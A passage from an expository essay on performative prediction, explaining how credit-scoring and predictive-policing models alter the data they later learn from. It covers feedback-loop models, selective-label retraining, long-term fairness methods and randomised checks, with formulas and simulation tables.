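where θ contains the formula's weights on those facts. If a fact adds to the predicted risk, applicants reduce it, and they reduce it more when its weight is larger or changing it is cheaper. Their chance of repaying stays the same. The lender's old formula therefore becomes less accurate, and retraining has to allow for the manipulation. When ε is small enough, it converges to a formula nearly as good as the best one available to a lender that anticipates the response.

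This convergence depends on how people behave. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that under the standard model, in which everyone calculates the best response exactly, stable points can disappear if even a small fraction of people don't respond at all. Some responses are also real improvements. An applicant who pays off a credit card to raise her score may become a safer borrower.

### Police patrols and the crimes they record

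Predictive policing systems use past incidents to decide where to send officers. One of the best known, PredPol, is based on a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate nearby. Officers go to the areas with the highest predicted rates, and the incidents they discover there become new data for the model.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing as an urn of coloured balls. A city has one officer and two areas, A and B, each with its own colour. Each morning, someone draws a ball to decide which area the officer visits, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of that area's colour. When the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols each receives is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so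 the system never learns that the rates are equal. When officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%.

The result assumes that the system learns only from crimes the officer discovers. Residents also report crimes, whether or not anyone is on patrol. Let *w* be the weight of discovered crimes in the records, and *a* and *b* the crime rates in A and B, with *b* the larger. If both discoveries and reports reflect the true rates, area A's long-run share of patrols is

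*s* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − κ*a*/(*a* + *b*)], where κ = (1 − *w*)(*a* + *b*) / [*w*(*b* − *a*)].

With rates of 10% and 11%, a share in proportion to crime would be 47.6%. The formula gives:

| Weight of discovered crimes | Patrols sent to area A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

The runaway loop is a serious danger for offences that police find themselves, but a much smaller one for burglary, which victims usually report. Ensign and colleagues also show that changing which incidents enter the system can remove the loop.

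The best-known simulation, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac in 2016, used drug crime in Oakland. Records of drug crime depend especially heavily on what police discover. They compared PredPol's predictions with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health surveys. The simulated system repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use.

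Crime reports from the public are also biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which the model found too few hotspots in districts where victims were less likely to go to the police. The simulation included no patrols, so feedback can't have caused the error.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with hot-spots policing, an older method that sends officers wherever past crime was densest. Both methods produced feedback. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so hot-spots policing might do better later. When they trained PredPol on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, it tended to send more officers to White neighbourhoods, contrary to what most people would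 expect from Oakland. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and on which crimes the records include.

None of this shows how a real police force behaves over several years. The urn model leaves out the possibility that patrols deter crime or that commanders overrule the map. In the one randomised trial that Semsar and colleagues discuss, human analysts in Los Angeles chose the hotspots on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. The trial found no significant difference between the two in the racial makeup of arrests. That is reassuring about the algorithm's immediate effect, but comparing days can't reveal drift that builds up slowly in the records.

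### Retraining on approved borrowers alone

A lender's decisions also determine which outcomes it sees, but the convergence theorem assumes it sees the outcome for every applicant. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on approved applicants can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows.

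In the proof, every applicant would repay a loan. A tenth of applicants are of one type and the rest are of another, and the model has a single weight that can raise the first type's score only by lowering the second's. With complete data, the best weight is zero, which gives both types the same score. But any positive weight leads the lender to approve only the smaller group. The lender then sees everyone with a high score repay, and retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The example is artificial, since a real model could give both groups high scores, but it shows that the failure can occur without any performative effect.

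Their remedy keeps the ordinary loss for approved applicants and uses a worst case for the rest. The lender supplies limits, *l* and *u*, on each refused applicant's chance of repaying, and the method penalises the model as though the truth were near whichever limit is worse for it. If κ now stands for the largest gap that one round of this method can leave between its model and the one that complete data would give, then after many rounds the distance from the stable model is at most

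κ / (1 − εβ/γ).

The gap κ is small when the lender refuses few people or the limits are narrow. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the method stays within this distance, but they don't prove that it converges.

Assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying narrows the limits for refused applicants. For example, if approved applicants with a certain score repay 80% of the time, and the chance can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of score, then refused applicants one unit lower repay between 65% and 95% of the time. In a simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the average limits for refused applicants narrowed to about 16% and 24%. The resulting model came closer to the stable one than any rival that also lacked refused applicants' outcomes. Replacing the 15 points with a figure 50% too high or too low barely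 changed the performative risk.

The main experiments let decisions change people's credit scores but not the chance of repayment at a given score, so they leave out the effect of interest in the earlier example. A lender also can't learn the similarity figure from approved applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from a small group accepted at random, so the lender again bears the cost of collecting missing outcomes.

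### Fairness over many rounds

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, May 2026), by the same three researchers, examines fairness. A common measure, equality of opportunity, compares the share of creditworthy people approved in each group. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay, and the lender approves 80 in one and 40 in the other. The true gap is 40 percentage points. But the lender has repayment records only for people it approved, so if it looks only at those records, it will find that it approved 100% of the creditworthy people in both groups. The paper proves that two other fairness measures can also be equal among approved applicants but unequal across all applicants.

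Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions leaves an error that depends on how many people the lender refuses. When the measure is the share of each group that would repay,

observed gap = true gap + (*r*₁*e*₁ − *r*₀*e*₀),

where *r* is a group's refusal rate and *e* is the average prediction error for its refused members. If the predictions are 10 points too high in both groups, and the lender refuses 60% of one group and 20% of the other, the observed gap is wrong by four points. To keep the true gap within some tolerance, it is enough to keep both the observed gap and this error within half of it.

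The paper's algorithm, SELLF, penalises observed gaps and encourages the policy to approve a wider variety of people, so that the predictions are based on better data. The table compares it with PPO, a standard method that maximises reward alone, and with POCAR, a fairness method that in this version had access to every true outcome. Each environment uses a different fairness measure.

| Method | Lending: gap | Lending: reward | Reoffending: gap | School admission: gap |
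|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| POCAR with all outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

SELLF nearly closed the lending gap but lost about a quarter of the reward. No method brought the school gap down to the target of 0.05. The guarantee requires that everyone the current policy might refuse had some chance of approval under an earlier one. A version that always refused the least promising applicants didn't meet this requirement, but still kept the lending gap at 0.05. These were simulations with simple rules, such as a credit score that rises by one point after repayment and falls by one after default. Training took 500,000 decisions, each about one simulated person, and few lenders could afford to explore on that scale with real loans.

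### Can an institution keep the effect in check?

A defender of learned scores can reply that most of these effects are small. If the slope in the lending example were 0.05 rather than 0.5, the default rate would settle at 10.5% instead of 20%, which would be little cause for concern. The size of the effect depends partly on the institution's power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. In a simple model, it falls to zero when two firms offer interchangeable services, because people can leave. The defender's reply is weaker for public bodies such as courts, because a defendant can't choose another one.

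Frequent retraining is a less convincing answer. It keeps predictions in line with outcomes, but in the lending example it raises the default rate from 10% to 20%, and in the urn model every new record reinforces the feedback loop.

Keeping a random group outside the system works better, because the institution can compare that group's outcomes with those of similar people inside it. The lender could offer 1,000 randomly chosen borrowers its lowest interest rate, whatever their scores, and compare them with 1,000 similar borrowers who pay the usual rate. At the stable point, about 10% of the first group and 20% of the second would default, and the estimated difference would be accurate to within about three percentage points. Lowering the predicted risk used to set the interest rate by 20 percentage points would have reduced defaults by 10 percentage points, so the slope is about 0.5. If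 the slope were 0.05, the lender would need about 52,000 borrowers in each group to detect the difference, but it would have little reason to measure such a small effect.

Old records can sometimes replace the experiment if the institution kept every prediction it made. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that adds the old prediction to the model's inputs, alongside the recorded facts, to estimate how the prediction affected the outcome. This generally fails if the prediction is a smooth, fixed function of those facts, because two people with the same recorded facts always got the same prediction. It can work if the institution randomised some predictions or sorted people into a few categories. The Wisconsin dropout study tested for an effect in this way, reasoning that an effective warning should make dropout less likely.

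Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that hospitals randomly choose which doctors or departments can see the model, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the doctors or departments that can't. A police force could send a few patrols to randomly chosen areas and use what they find to check its map, although crime may move from one area to another and make the comparison less reliable.

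The lender also has to use the random group to change how it models risk. If it only retrained its model on borrowers paying the lowest rate, it would predict a default rate of 10%, raise the interest accordingly, and see 15% default. Unlike an ordinary risk score, the model needs to take the lender's decision, the interest rate, as an input so that it can predict defaults at each rate the lender might charge.
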